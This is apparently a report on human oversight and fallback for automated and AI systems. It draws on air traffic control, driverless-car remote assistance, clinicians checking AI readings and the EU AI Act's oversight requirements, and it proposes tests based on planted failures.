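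These protections are imperfect, as the 2025 Washington collision showed, but many overseers of AI have hardly any of them. A manager who checks an AI's ranking of job applicants needs no licence, and nobody can measure errors in the ranking as directly as the distance between two aircraft.

Air traffic is unusually hard in other respects. The controller has only minutes to act, several conflicts may develop at once, and the traffic cannot be paused.

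Some of these findings therefore apply more widely than others. Almost anyone who supervises reliable software is likely to miss rare failures, and unused skills probably fade in other jobs too. The shortage of time to step in matters only where harm follows quickly. Controllers' good record in real outages depended on daily practice and the power to stop traffic, so a field without these cannot count on similar results.

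### Handover, error detection and joint performance

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways oversight can reduce harm. The first is handover, which is the job of a human fallback. In error detection, the person spots bad outputs and decides whether to override them. Synergy requires the person to correct the AI when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right, ideally so well that the two outperform either alone.

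Air traffic control gives some reason to doubt that these are increasingly demanding in the order given, because a controller who takes over after a silent failure has to detect the error before the handover can begin, and then run the whole sector.

An appendix applies the framework to air traffic control. It describes controllers who continuously compare the AI's predictions with what the aircraft are doing and can accept a recommendation, change it, override it, or switch the function off and work manually. According to the appendix, oversight is almost always feasible because many organisations have basic backup systems that let all aircraft land if the main ones become unusable. This agrees with the record of real outages, but in both cases the controllers are already working the traffic.

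Gaube and colleagues also consider people other than the one at the console. Engineers can study error patterns over weeks, and compliance staff can demand changes. They may find faults that no controller would notice in one shift, although too late to help aircraft already affected.

How useful a person can be in any of these roles depends heavily on the available time and on how visible the error is:

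| Available time | Error easy to see | Error hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | A car heads towards a pedestrian in plain view | A moving car misreads a temporary road sign |
| Minutes | Separation software stops and sounds an alarm | Separation software misses one pair of jets |
| Hours or longer | A program written by a software agent fails its tests | An AI reading misses a torn ligament |

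When harm is seconds away, training makes little difference, and safety has to come mainly from automatic protection. People are most likely to correct an error when they can see it and have hours to deal with it. Extra time helps much less with a hidden error unless the person has a reason to look for it and a way to check that does not depend on the AI.

### Driverless cars with a remote or onboard human

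A Waymo robotaxi has no human driver, but it can request help from a remote assistant. The assistants generally do not steer or brake. They give guidance when a car cannot proceed or is uncertain how to, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a critical 2026 report on seven driverless-car companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office. This is one of the easiest forms of handover, because the car identifies the problem and may already have stopped.

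NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, in which a Waymo car stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. In this case the automation had behaved safely until the human fallback gave it a wrong answer.

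Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the assistant was not the only one to get it wrong. The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant said no. The companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but it did not do so here. No one outside Waymo can work out how often such mistakes happen, because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene. One wrong answer in 1,000 would be worrying at a busy company, but one in ten million would be much less so.

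Remote assistants can do almost nothing about a sudden hazard. In Santa Monica, a Waymo travelling at 17 miles an hour braked but hit a child, who had minor injuries. In the NTSB's account, the remote assistant's involvement began after the collision, with a call to the emergency services. Waymo told Markey's office that a message takes about 150 milliseconds each way between a car and its US assistants. Even if an assistant could brake the car and reacted within a second, a car going 17 miles an hour would travel about ten metres before the command arrived.

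One assistant may also have to help many cars. Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or roughly one for every 43 cars. That may be ample when cars need help at different times. But on 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals across San Francisco. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog developed, as Waymo acknowledged in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). If 500 cars each asked one question at the same moment and each answer took 30 seconds, 70 assistants would need just over three and a half minutes to answer them all, and the cars might ask again at the next junction.

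Air traffic engineers would recognise this as a common-cause failure. The event that triggered the cars' requests for help also overloaded the people who were supposed to answer them. Nobody could have predicted this from the average number of requests per assistant.

Unlike aircraft in flight, cars can stop, but a stopped car may be a hazard to others. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) says that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could obstruct the roads in an earthquake or fire. In San Francisco some robotaxis blocked others, and a post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that freeing them may require moving particular cars first. An assistant who deals with each car separately could miss this, much as a controller could solve one conflict and create another. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and brought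 them back to depots in waves. Like a ground stop, this reduced the demand on the people in the fallback role.

Putting the person in the car shortens the delay but does not guarantee that they will prevent a crash. Tesla reported nine robotaxi crashes in Austin between July and November 2025, all with a safety monitor on board, according to Electrek's *Tesla's own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans*. Other drivers may have caused some of them, and the count excludes crashes that monitors prevented. In at least two Tesla crashes since July 2025, a remote operator was driving while a monitor sat behind the wheel, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In one, the monitor had asked for help, and the operator sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence.

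### Clinicians who check AI readings

A clinician reading a scan usually does not need to act within seconds. *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for a ruptured knee ligament in 200 scans. Each clinician read all the scans with and without AI help, in random order and with a two-week gap. Accuracy rose from 87.2 percent without the AI to 96.4 percent with it.

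An error counted as automation bias if a clinician had been right alone but was wrong after seeing a wrong AI diagnosis. Of the 290 errors made with AI help, 132 (45.5 percent) met this definition. Without the AI, the same clinicians made about 1,020 errors. The AI removed most of those errors and added some new ones, so the new ones made up a large share of a much smaller total.

The published breakdown of the 8,000 assisted readings allows a more useful comparison:

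| Share of readings the clinicians got right | AI was right (91% of readings) | AI was wrong (9%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI help | 88% | 77% |
| With AI help | 99% | 67% |

The AI alone was right about 91 percent of the time, and clinicians and the AI together did better than either alone, which Gaube and colleagues call synergy. But the clinicians became worse at detecting the AI's errors. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would miss this, just as a fall in total risk can hide a weaker human backup in air traffic control.

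Even the 45.5 percent probably overstates the AI's influence. In 0.8 percent of readings, clinicians who had been wrong alone were right when using the AI, although the AI was wrong. The AI is unlikely to have caused this, so some clinicians changed their minds between readings for other reasons. Some of the changes from right to wrong must also have been chance.

The clinicians had seen examples of the AI's mistakes, and the screen showed its confidence level. The AI still misled them most often when its confidence was low. All 20 clinicians the researchers interviewed denied that it had misled them. Self-assessment is therefore a poor safeguard here, as it was for controllers in the 1999 monitoring experiment.

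Wang and colleagues estimated that hiding the AI's diagnosis for the riskiest 8 percent of scans would cut the misleading cases by 41.7 percent and total errors by 8.6 percent. This would also give clinicians some unaided practice. But they calculated these reductions from existing answers and did not run another test.

A study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion*, found a far larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. The results are good evidence that expertise gives only partial protection. But a clinic would soon stop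 using an AI that was wrong that often, and the radiologists knew they were in a study, so the results are no better than the controller studies as a source of a miss rate for a safety case.

None of this evidence shows whether clinicians could take over if the AI stopped. To find out, researchers have to measure clinicians' unaided work after they have become used to the AI, as the Polish endoscopy study did.

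### People who approve a software agent's actions

A software agent may edit files, send messages or spend money on a user's behalf, and may ask for approval before some of these steps. Because the agent waits for an answer, the user doesn't face the time limit that makes a controller's takeover so difficult, which makes approval look like a strong safeguard.

The weakness is that an agent may make so many requests that users stop reading them closely, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warned. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, one in 500 is harmful, and each takes 30 seconds to read properly. The user would have to spend 100 minutes a day reading to find one harmful request every two and a half days. A user who reads only one in ten properly would stop about a tenth of the harmful ones. The agent would wait for a proper check, but the user has other work to do. Gaube and colleagues add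 that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.

If only ten of the 200 requests are for actions the user could not undo, asking about those alone would take five minutes a day. The developer would have to know in advance which actions are irreversible. Steps that look harmless individually can also do damage together. A user might approve copying customer records to a test server in the morning and opening that server to outsiders in the afternoon. To see the danger, they would have to remember the first request when they read the second, or have some understanding of the whole task.

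The user also needs that picture to finish the job if the agent gets stuck. Someone who has approved hundreds of changes without reading them is out of the loop, but they can take a day to catch up if nothing urgent depends on the work.

Gaube and colleagues suggest that real-time human oversight may be infeasible in systems where several agents interact, and that designers may need to set limits before the system runs. For example, an agent without access to the payment system cannot make a bad payment, even if its user isn't paying attention. Mallard's rule that aircraft must stay safe for 15 minutes without further instructions gives the same kind of protection.

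### What is new in learned systems

Much of the air traffic research involved software that followed rules its designers had written. Many newer AI systems learn their behaviour from data, which makes a human fallback's work harder.

Other AI systems often make errors that look plausible. A fluent but mistaken diagnosis looks much like a correct one, unlike the obvious error of a jet that appears to jump 40 miles across a controller's display. Explanations from the AI may not help. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the EU's data protection supervisor, describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with the help of software. Their choices became less accurate when the software gave a wrong recommendation with an easily understood explanation.

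Learned systems can also change with each update, which may leave a person's knowledge of their weaknesses out of date. If the provider updated the software monthly, a controller who meets one software failure every 100 days would see about three updates between failures. In air traffic control, according to Gaube and colleagues, changes often have to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before use. In other fields, a person overseeing a system may learn of an update only by noticing that the system behaves differently.

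Updates may also fail to fix the fault they target. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had been passing stopped school buses. On 6 November 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, as Chen (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had fully deployed the new software, according to The Machine Record. The count covers almost a year after the update, so the fix may have reduced the problem without ending it. The Austin incident also came after the update, and better bus recognition would not have corrected the assistant's answer.

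Finally, nobody can list all the ways a learned system may fail. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep meeting situations they have no script for as the service expands to more cities. An overseer could prepare for known faults with written instructions, as one European control centre did, but would also need broader practice at recognising that something was wrong.

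These are differences of degree. The British flight-plan system followed written rules and still failed on a plan its designers had not anticipated. The difficulty of foreseeing failures is therefore a reason to apply the air traffic findings to learned systems, probably with less optimism.

### Whether slow decisions suit human oversight better

Air traffic may be a misleading model for most AI decisions. Decisions about loans, benefits and jobs can take days. The reviewer can ask for more documents or consult a colleague, and an appeal may reverse a mistake. Each case arrives as a file, so the reviewer doesn't have to take over suddenly or catch up on a situation that is still changing.

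This is a good argument against applying the recovery times in the controller studies to such work. It is strongest when the reviewer can check the AI against independent evidence, has the time and authority to act, and can correct a mistake before it does lasting harm. If a benefits system flags an applicant whose declared income conflicts with tax records, a caseworker, unlike a controller with two minutes to separate two jets, has time to ask for a payslip and find out which figure is right.

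But reviewers may have little time for each case even when the decision is slow. Suppose an office receives 600 cases a day and has five reviewers, each with six hours for reviewing. They have three minutes per case, though the applicant may wait a month for an answer. The EDPS cites social media moderators who have seconds to judge a post that software has flagged. People also may not use the time they have. In the knee study, average reading time fell from 14 seconds to 9.4 with AI help.

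Organisations can also discourage reviewers from disagreeing. Poland's employment service used software between 2014 and 2019 to decide how much support job seekers should get. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but they had heavy workloads, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated demands to repay benefits, but many approved them without proper review because targets rewarded volume. More time per case would not have been enough to solve either problem.

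It also would not necessarily make reviewers fairer. The EU's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions, using one AI system designed to reduce bias and another that was not. According to the EDPS, the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

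Slow decisions may also give reviewers less chance to learn. A controller who misjudges a turn usually finds out within minutes. But a lender who wrongly accepts the AI's advice to reject an applicant may never find out, because nobody sees whether that person would have repaid. The lender could test the advice by approving a small random sample of the applicants the AI advises rejecting, though some of those loans would go bad.

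## What the EU AI Act requires of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for high-risk systems, which include software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers, and much of the software that reads medical scans. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee such a system while it runs. Because the article covers all these fields, it gives little detail about any particular job, and much depends on how regulators and standards bodies fill that in.

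### The aim and the division of duties

Most of Article 14 concerns the provider, the organisation that develops the system. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The Act does not define "effectively" or set a success rate. The provider's duty is to make oversight possible, so it could comply even if the person on duty never looked at the screen.

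Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. This applies particularly to risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Article 14 therefore leaves overseers the risks that designers could not remove, much as the designers Bainbridge described left operators the tasks they could not automate. For separation software, those risks would include silent failures that nobody anticipated.

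Oversight measures have to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build them into the system where this is technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. For example, the provider would build in an alarm for lost radar data, and the control centre would limit how long one controller may monitor. The provider has to identify the deployer's measures before the sale, when it may not know how busy the centre's sectors are or whether the centre has a simulator.

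Article 14 sets a minimum number of human checkers only for software that identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border work. Separate checks are sensible because a second person who already knows the first one's answer may just agree with it.

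### The five abilities and the steps of a takeover

The provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". They correspond only roughly to what a controller has to do after a failure:

| Ability in Article 14 | Step of a takeover it helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and monitor it for anomalies | Noticing the failure | How soon, and how many failures a person may miss |
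| Stay aware of automation bias | Noticing the failure | Whether awareness changes what people do |
| Interpret the output correctly | Understanding the failure | Failures that produce no output |
| Decline to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Correcting one decision | Whether the person can find a better decision in time |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | Preventing further wrong actions | Who does the work afterwards |

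The Act's strongest requirement for human oversight is that overseers be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". This gives a regulator grounds to object to software that fails silently when an alarm was feasible. The law still depends on the overseer's vigilance to catch failures that nobody foresaw.

The Act requires only that overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. Awareness may not be enough, since the clinicians in the knee study had seen examples of the AI's mistakes and still followed many of its wrong outputs. The clause also emphasizes systems that advise human decision-makers. A human fallback has a somewhat different problem, because a controller who trusts separation software may never look at the pair of jets it missed.

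Interpretation likewise assumes that there is something to interpret. A controller can examine a proposed turn, but missing proposals leave nothing on the display.

Overriding works well for a loan decision because a bank can usually reverse it the next day. An air traffic controller can also countermand a turn, but after one minute the jet will have flown eight nautical miles in the wrong direction. The right not to use the system "in any particular situation" also helps little when a sector has twice the traffic a person can handle.

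All five abilities concern the software rather than the work it was doing. An overseer could understand the system perfectly, distrust it to the right degree and know how to stop it, yet be unable to keep 30 aircraft safely apart.

Article 14 therefore does not explicitly require a person's recovery time to be shorter than the time available, and it does not mention workload. Suppose two centres buy the same separation software, and one runs it with 18 aircraft in a sector and the other with 36. The displays, manuals and buttons are identical, but based on the earlier example, a controller at the first centre would have two conflicts to resolve after a failure, while a controller at the second would have about eight.

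A regulator could still apply the article's general wording to these matters. It is hard to call oversight effective if the overseer cannot act before the harm occurs, and traffic density is plainly part of the context of use. That seems the better reading, but a provider could prefer a narrower one, and the text contains no figure that would rule it out.

### What the deployer has to add

Article 26 fills part of the gap. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Authority would have mattered in the Polish employment service, where some managers prohibited advisers from overriding the software. Support could reasonably include enough staff to handle a sudden increase in workload.

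The Act's requirement that overseers be competent is the closest it comes to requiring that they retain their skills. If the deployer expects an overseer to take over, that competence should include being able to do the task without the AI. But Article 26 doesn't specify how a deployer should establish that ability or how often overseers must practise, whereas the American rules for reactor operators specify a number of shifts per quarter. A centre might argue that a controller who qualified 15 years ago and has monitored software ever since is still competent, and the Act alone would not settle the question.

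The deployer also remains free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's measures. This is practical, since a provider can't run another organisation's roster. It also means that the deployer can decide how much simulator time to pay for, even if the provider recommends monthly sessions.

Deployers must monitor the system in use, and suspend it and inform the authorities if they have reason to think it poses a risk. They must keep its automatic logs for a suitable period of at least six months. That minimum is far too short for rare failures. At the earlier centre, where the better software failed about once every 100 days, six months of logs would cover about two failures. Even those might not be marked as failures, because software that fails to detect a conflict would not normally record one.

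Article 4 imposes a weaker training duty, which already applies. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, now requires them to take measures that support AI literacy, but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26's competence requirement remains but does not apply yet.

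### Stopping the software while the aircraft keep flying

The fifth ability includes interrupting the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". For many systems this is a strong safeguard. If an employer stops software that ranks job applicants, the applications wait until somebody reads them.

Separation software is different because halting it does not halt the aircraft. If "system" means only the software, a program that shuts down cleanly has reached a safe state, even if two jets are converging. If the safe state must also cover the process the software controls, a stop button is not enough. The second reading fits the article's aim of reducing risks to people much better, but the text does not state it explicitly.

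A complete stop could also make matters worse. If the software has mishandled one pair of aircraft among 36, stopping it would leave the controller to handle the other 34 as well. Article 14 also allows for intervening in part of the system, which would usually be safer, as with the block on a single aircraft in NASA's 2012 prototype.

Mallard's 15-minute planning rule suggests how a designer could provide a real safe state. If aircraft take 15 minutes to cross a sector and no more enter once the software stops, the last aircraft would leave just as the guarantee ran out. But the controller would have to close the sector at once, and the neighbouring sectors would have to be able to accept the departing traffic.

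A regulator applying the stop requirement to air traffic would need to ask how long the aircraft stay safe after somebody presses the stop button. The answer would be a number of minutes that engineers can test.

### Whether Article 14 binds air traffic systems

Article 14 doesn't apply directly to the software that separates aircraft. A system can become high-risk under the Act in two ways, and separation software appears to meet neither set of conditions.

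One way a system can count as high-risk is through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. As reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, its infrastructure category covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Air traffic is not on the list. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives an AI fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing centre as an example of a high-risk system. The controller could therefore be high-risk even if the software that keeps aircraft separated, running on a computer it protects, was not.

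An AI system can also be high-risk under Annex I, which lists EU product-safety laws. This applies if the system is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an independent safety assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) calls the list exhaustive. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I*, the list includes the main aviation safety law, Regulation 2018/1139, but only for unmanned aircraft and their engines, parts and remote-control equipment. It also includes a law on aviation security, which covers matters such as passenger screening.

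Even for drones, Article 14 would not apply directly. Aviation law is in Section B of Annex I, and Article 2(2) exempts products under Section B laws from most of the Act, including Article 14. Lawmakers expected each sector's own rules to incorporate equivalent requirements.

Article 108 connects the Act to air traffic control by amending the aviation safety law. According to an extract in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts certain aviation rules about AI safety components. The Digital Omnibus extended this requirement to seven more articles of the aviation law. Two of them let the Commission set rules for air traffic controllers and for the organisations that train them. The extension may be the most useful change for human fallback, because those rules could require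 controllers to practise taking over.

A duty to take requirements "into account" is weaker than a duty to apply them. According to the preamble to the omnibus, the Commission should consider the technical features of aviation and not interfere with its existing system of certification and enforcement. The Commission's duty arises only when it adopts new rules, so the duty sets no compliance date for separation software.

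Article 108 also refers only to the part of the Act that sets requirements for the systems themselves. Article 26 is in the next part, so aviation rule-makers need not take into account the deployer's duty to assign oversight to people with competence and authority. That omission may not matter much, because aviation already licenses controllers, but the licensing rules were written for people who separate traffic themselves and would have to be adapted for people who mostly monitor automation.

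Separation software would count as a safety component because its purpose is to prevent collisions. A European version of the FAA's planning tool is harder to classify. The omnibus excludes software used solely for non-safety aspects of efficiency or optimisation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A bad forecast could overload a sector, though the controller could refuse the extra aircraft. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the danger must be more than a theoretical possibility, so there are arguments for classifying the tool either way.

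### When the requirements apply

The Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. As of December 2026, no one yet has to comply with Article 14 or Article 26. The dates depend on the kind of system:

| AI system | Position under the Act | Application date |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking job applicants or scoring borrowers | Annex III, so Articles 14 and 26 apply directly | 2 December 2027 |
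| Medical software that needs an independent assessment | Annex I, Section A, so both apply directly | 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety components in machinery | Moved to Section B, with equivalent requirements to come in machinery law | 2 August 2028 |
| Driverless cars and drones | Section B, so requirements come through vehicle and aviation rules | No general date |
| Software that separates aircraft | In neither annex, but aviation rule-makers must take Article 14 into account | No date for the software |

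Article 108 itself has applied since 27 July 2026, so the Commission must already follow it when it writes aviation rules.

Systems that are on the market before the relevant date come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. New units of the same unchanged model are also exempt. High-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Some overseers will therefore work for years with systems whose providers didn't have to design them for oversight.

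### What EASA proposes for aviation

EASA, the aviation safety agency, is drafting the rules that would bring these requirements into aviation. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) wrote that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and called for a workable human role that includes training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery. Recovery is the important addition because Article 14 covers intervention but not recovery afterward.

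The paper also suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. This comes close to asking whether the controller has enough time, but an applicant might answer with either a simulator trial or just a written assurance.

EASA classifies AI by how much it leaves to people. Level 1 AI assists a person, for example by suggesting turns. Level 2 AI makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight. Level 3 AI operates with little or no human involvement in real time. Level 2 is broad enough to cover both a controller who has two minutes to veto each turn and one who acts only after a failure. These two jobs call for different evidence, and trials of the first would not justify approving the second.

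EASA published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and describes it as a response to the Act's high-risk requirements. The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and covers Levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add the framework to the rules for each area of aviation. EASA's plan for this work lists the regulations on controller licensing, air traffic services and ground equipment among those the agency may amend, so the changes could cover controllers, their organisations and the software they use.

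In June 2026 the agency also released draft guidance on Level 3 systems. EASA (2026) says that these systems could allow operations in which the human user is remote or absent. In dense traffic, admitting that nobody can take over separation may be safer than naming a fallback who cannot do the job. The software and the automatic protection would then have to meet the whole safety target without counting on a person to intervene.

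The agency's guidance also mentions loss of skill. EASA slides published by ICAO, the United Nations aviation body, list the "risk of de-skilling" in an ethics-based assessment, next to a provision on adapting training to AI. That is welcome, but skill also determines how often a controller recovers from a failure, so the safety calculation should include it too.

EASA suggests that an AI-based tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. This is reasonable when an engineer recalculates each result by another method. But if an organisation could meet the condition by having a tired employee approve hundreds of plausible outputs, it could use human oversight to avoid testing the tool.

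EASA's documents are non-binding proposals and guidance. Their value for human fallback will depend largely on whether they eventually set a time limit and a required success rate for "recovery".

### The legal criticism and the defence

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that the Act's focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of automation bias. They also question whether a law should require awareness of a psychological tendency rather than regulate the risk directly. Article 14 makes this awareness part of what the provider must enable, but *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, presents it as something deployers have to secure.

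Proving a breach would also be difficult. If a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis from an AI, an investigator cannot easily tell whether the doctor deferred to it or would have made the same mistake alone. In the knee study, researchers could estimate the difference only because each clinician read every scan twice. A regulator could more easily check whether the provider had tested people with and without the AI. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards supporting the Act refer to current research on automation bias, which could lead to such tests.

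A provider that follows the EU's officially recognised standards is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover, so the content of the oversight standard will matter a great deal. If it requires only a training leaflet that mentions automation bias, providing one will probably be enough to comply.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. The policies can then legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer any criticism of its software by pointing to the person who checks it. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption.

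The 2025 report by the EU's data protection supervisor gives this argument some support with the example of Robodebt, whose debt demands were barely checked. Cases like this show that a system can do harm despite nominal oversight, but not how often this happens, because schemes in which reviewers caught the errors attract far less attention.

Defenders of the Act can reply that human oversight under Article 14 is one requirement among several and was never meant to make a bad system acceptable. Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and other articles cover data quality, records, information for deployers, accuracy and robustness. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans. A provider whose separation software regularly missed conflicts could not comply just by having a controller supervise it.

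This is a good answer to the claim that the Act relies on human oversight alone. It is also a reason not to expect Article 14 to fully explain how humans should take over from AI systems, since the article has to cover systems that handle job applications as well as medical devices. A fixed recovery time would make no sense for most of the systems it governs.

The defence is less convincing when a provider includes the overseer's contribution in its risk assessment without measuring that contribution. If the overseer has become as weak a backup as the controller in the earlier software upgrade example, the remaining risk is five times the documented level, even though the provider may meet every other requirement. Green's demand for evidence is therefore worth adopting even if the rest of the criticism is too harsh.

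### From checklists to planted failures

The easiest way to check compliance is to inspect documents and equipment. An assessor can confirm that the manual describes the system's limits, that a stop function exists, and that the deployer has named trained overseers. These checks would catch a provider that had ignored Article 14, but they would not show whether anyone could take over from the system.

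In a better test, the tester would tell controllers that the software has failed and time how long they take to make the traffic safe. This would measure recovery, but the hardest part of a silent failure is noticing it, and the tester would have to plant a failure without warning to measure that.

Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have set in advance. Regulators or standards bodies could build on this requirement by asking for a threshold for the person and the software together, such as a miss rate below 5 percent. A miss would be any failure that the controller did not notice and make safe in the time available.

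Suppose the true miss rate were exactly 5 percent. The chance that *n* independent recoveries would all succeed is 0.95ⁿ. To rule out a rate that high with 95 percent confidence, this chance must be no more than 5 percent:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4.

The tester therefore needs 59 recoveries without a single miss. If the plan allows for one miss, the number rises to 93. Other thresholds need very different numbers:

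| Miss rate to rule out | Recoveries needed with no misses | Recoveries needed with one miss allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

A small test is also likely to reject people who are good enough. Controllers with a true miss rate of only 2 percent would get through 59 trials without a miss about 30 percent of the time. A provider that expects to pass should plan a larger test and decide beforehand how many misses to allow. It must not keep adding trials until the result looks acceptable.

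The 59 recoveries should come from 59 controllers, because each person can be properly surprised only once. Testing silent and announced failures separately, each in moderate and heavy traffic, would take four groups of 59, or 236 people. A centre with 100 controllers could not do this alone, but several centres could pool their results if they used the same software and had similar traffic and training.

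Providers need less evidence if they claim a lower recovery rate for the overseer. In the earlier safety case, controllers needed to recover from at least 80 percent of the software's failures. Fourteen recoveries in a row would be enough to support that figure, while a provider that claimed 99 percent would need 299.

The conditions of the trial matter as much as the number of successes. The trial should use the densest traffic the design allows, and controllers who have gone as long without manual practice as they would in service. Otherwise it would omit the same two factors that Article 14 omits. Fifty-nine successes by well-practised controllers handling a dozen aircraft would not show that out-of-practice controllers could handle dense traffic.

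Testers could carefully plant some failures in live operations. Airport security already projects images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. A fictitious aircraft on a controller's display would be dangerous, because the controller might turn a real aircraft to avoid it. But software that had found a real conflict ten minutes ahead could withhold it from the controller for two minutes, then resolve it as usual. This would test only whether the controller noticed the conflict, so testers would still need a simulator to test the takeover.

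The European Union now lets member states allow real-world tests of products under Section B laws, such as driverless cars and drones, to check whether they meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight. A regulator could use these tests to see whether remote operators notice planted faults, provided that an automatic safeguard was in place to prevent harm.

A passing result would also become outdated, because the software is updated and controllers who learned to separate traffic by hand retire. An authority that accepted 59 recoveries in the first year would need to repeat the test after major updates, and again once most of the staff had learned the job with the software already in place.

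## Who is blamed when the fallback fails

The AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to particular people, so after an accident there will usually be a named person whose job was to prevent it. That person may have had no realistic chance of preventing the accident. If they take the blame anyway, the people who designed the arrangement have less reason to change it.

### The moral crumple zone

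In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) argued that the human operator of a highly automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The crumple zone protects the people in the car, but blaming the operator protects the technology. Designers, managers, regulators and operators all share control of such a system, but responsibility tends to stay with the person nearest the accident. Elish thinks this can happen without anyone intending it.

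One of Elish's main cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room did not show the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the trouble began, but had kept the reactor running. News reports focused on human error. The presidential commission described systemic problems but also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

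Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people, after its pilots failed to take over safely from the autopilot. The autopilot had disconnected when ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and one pilot then pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The stall warning stopped when the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading, then sounded again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them. French investigators listed training and the feedback the crew received among the causes, but American news reports emphasised the pilots' confusion.

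Elish traces part of the problem to certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the pilot is officially the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned. Regulators could repeat this mistake in air traffic control by approving separation software because it gives the controller two minutes' warning, without checking that two minutes is enough.

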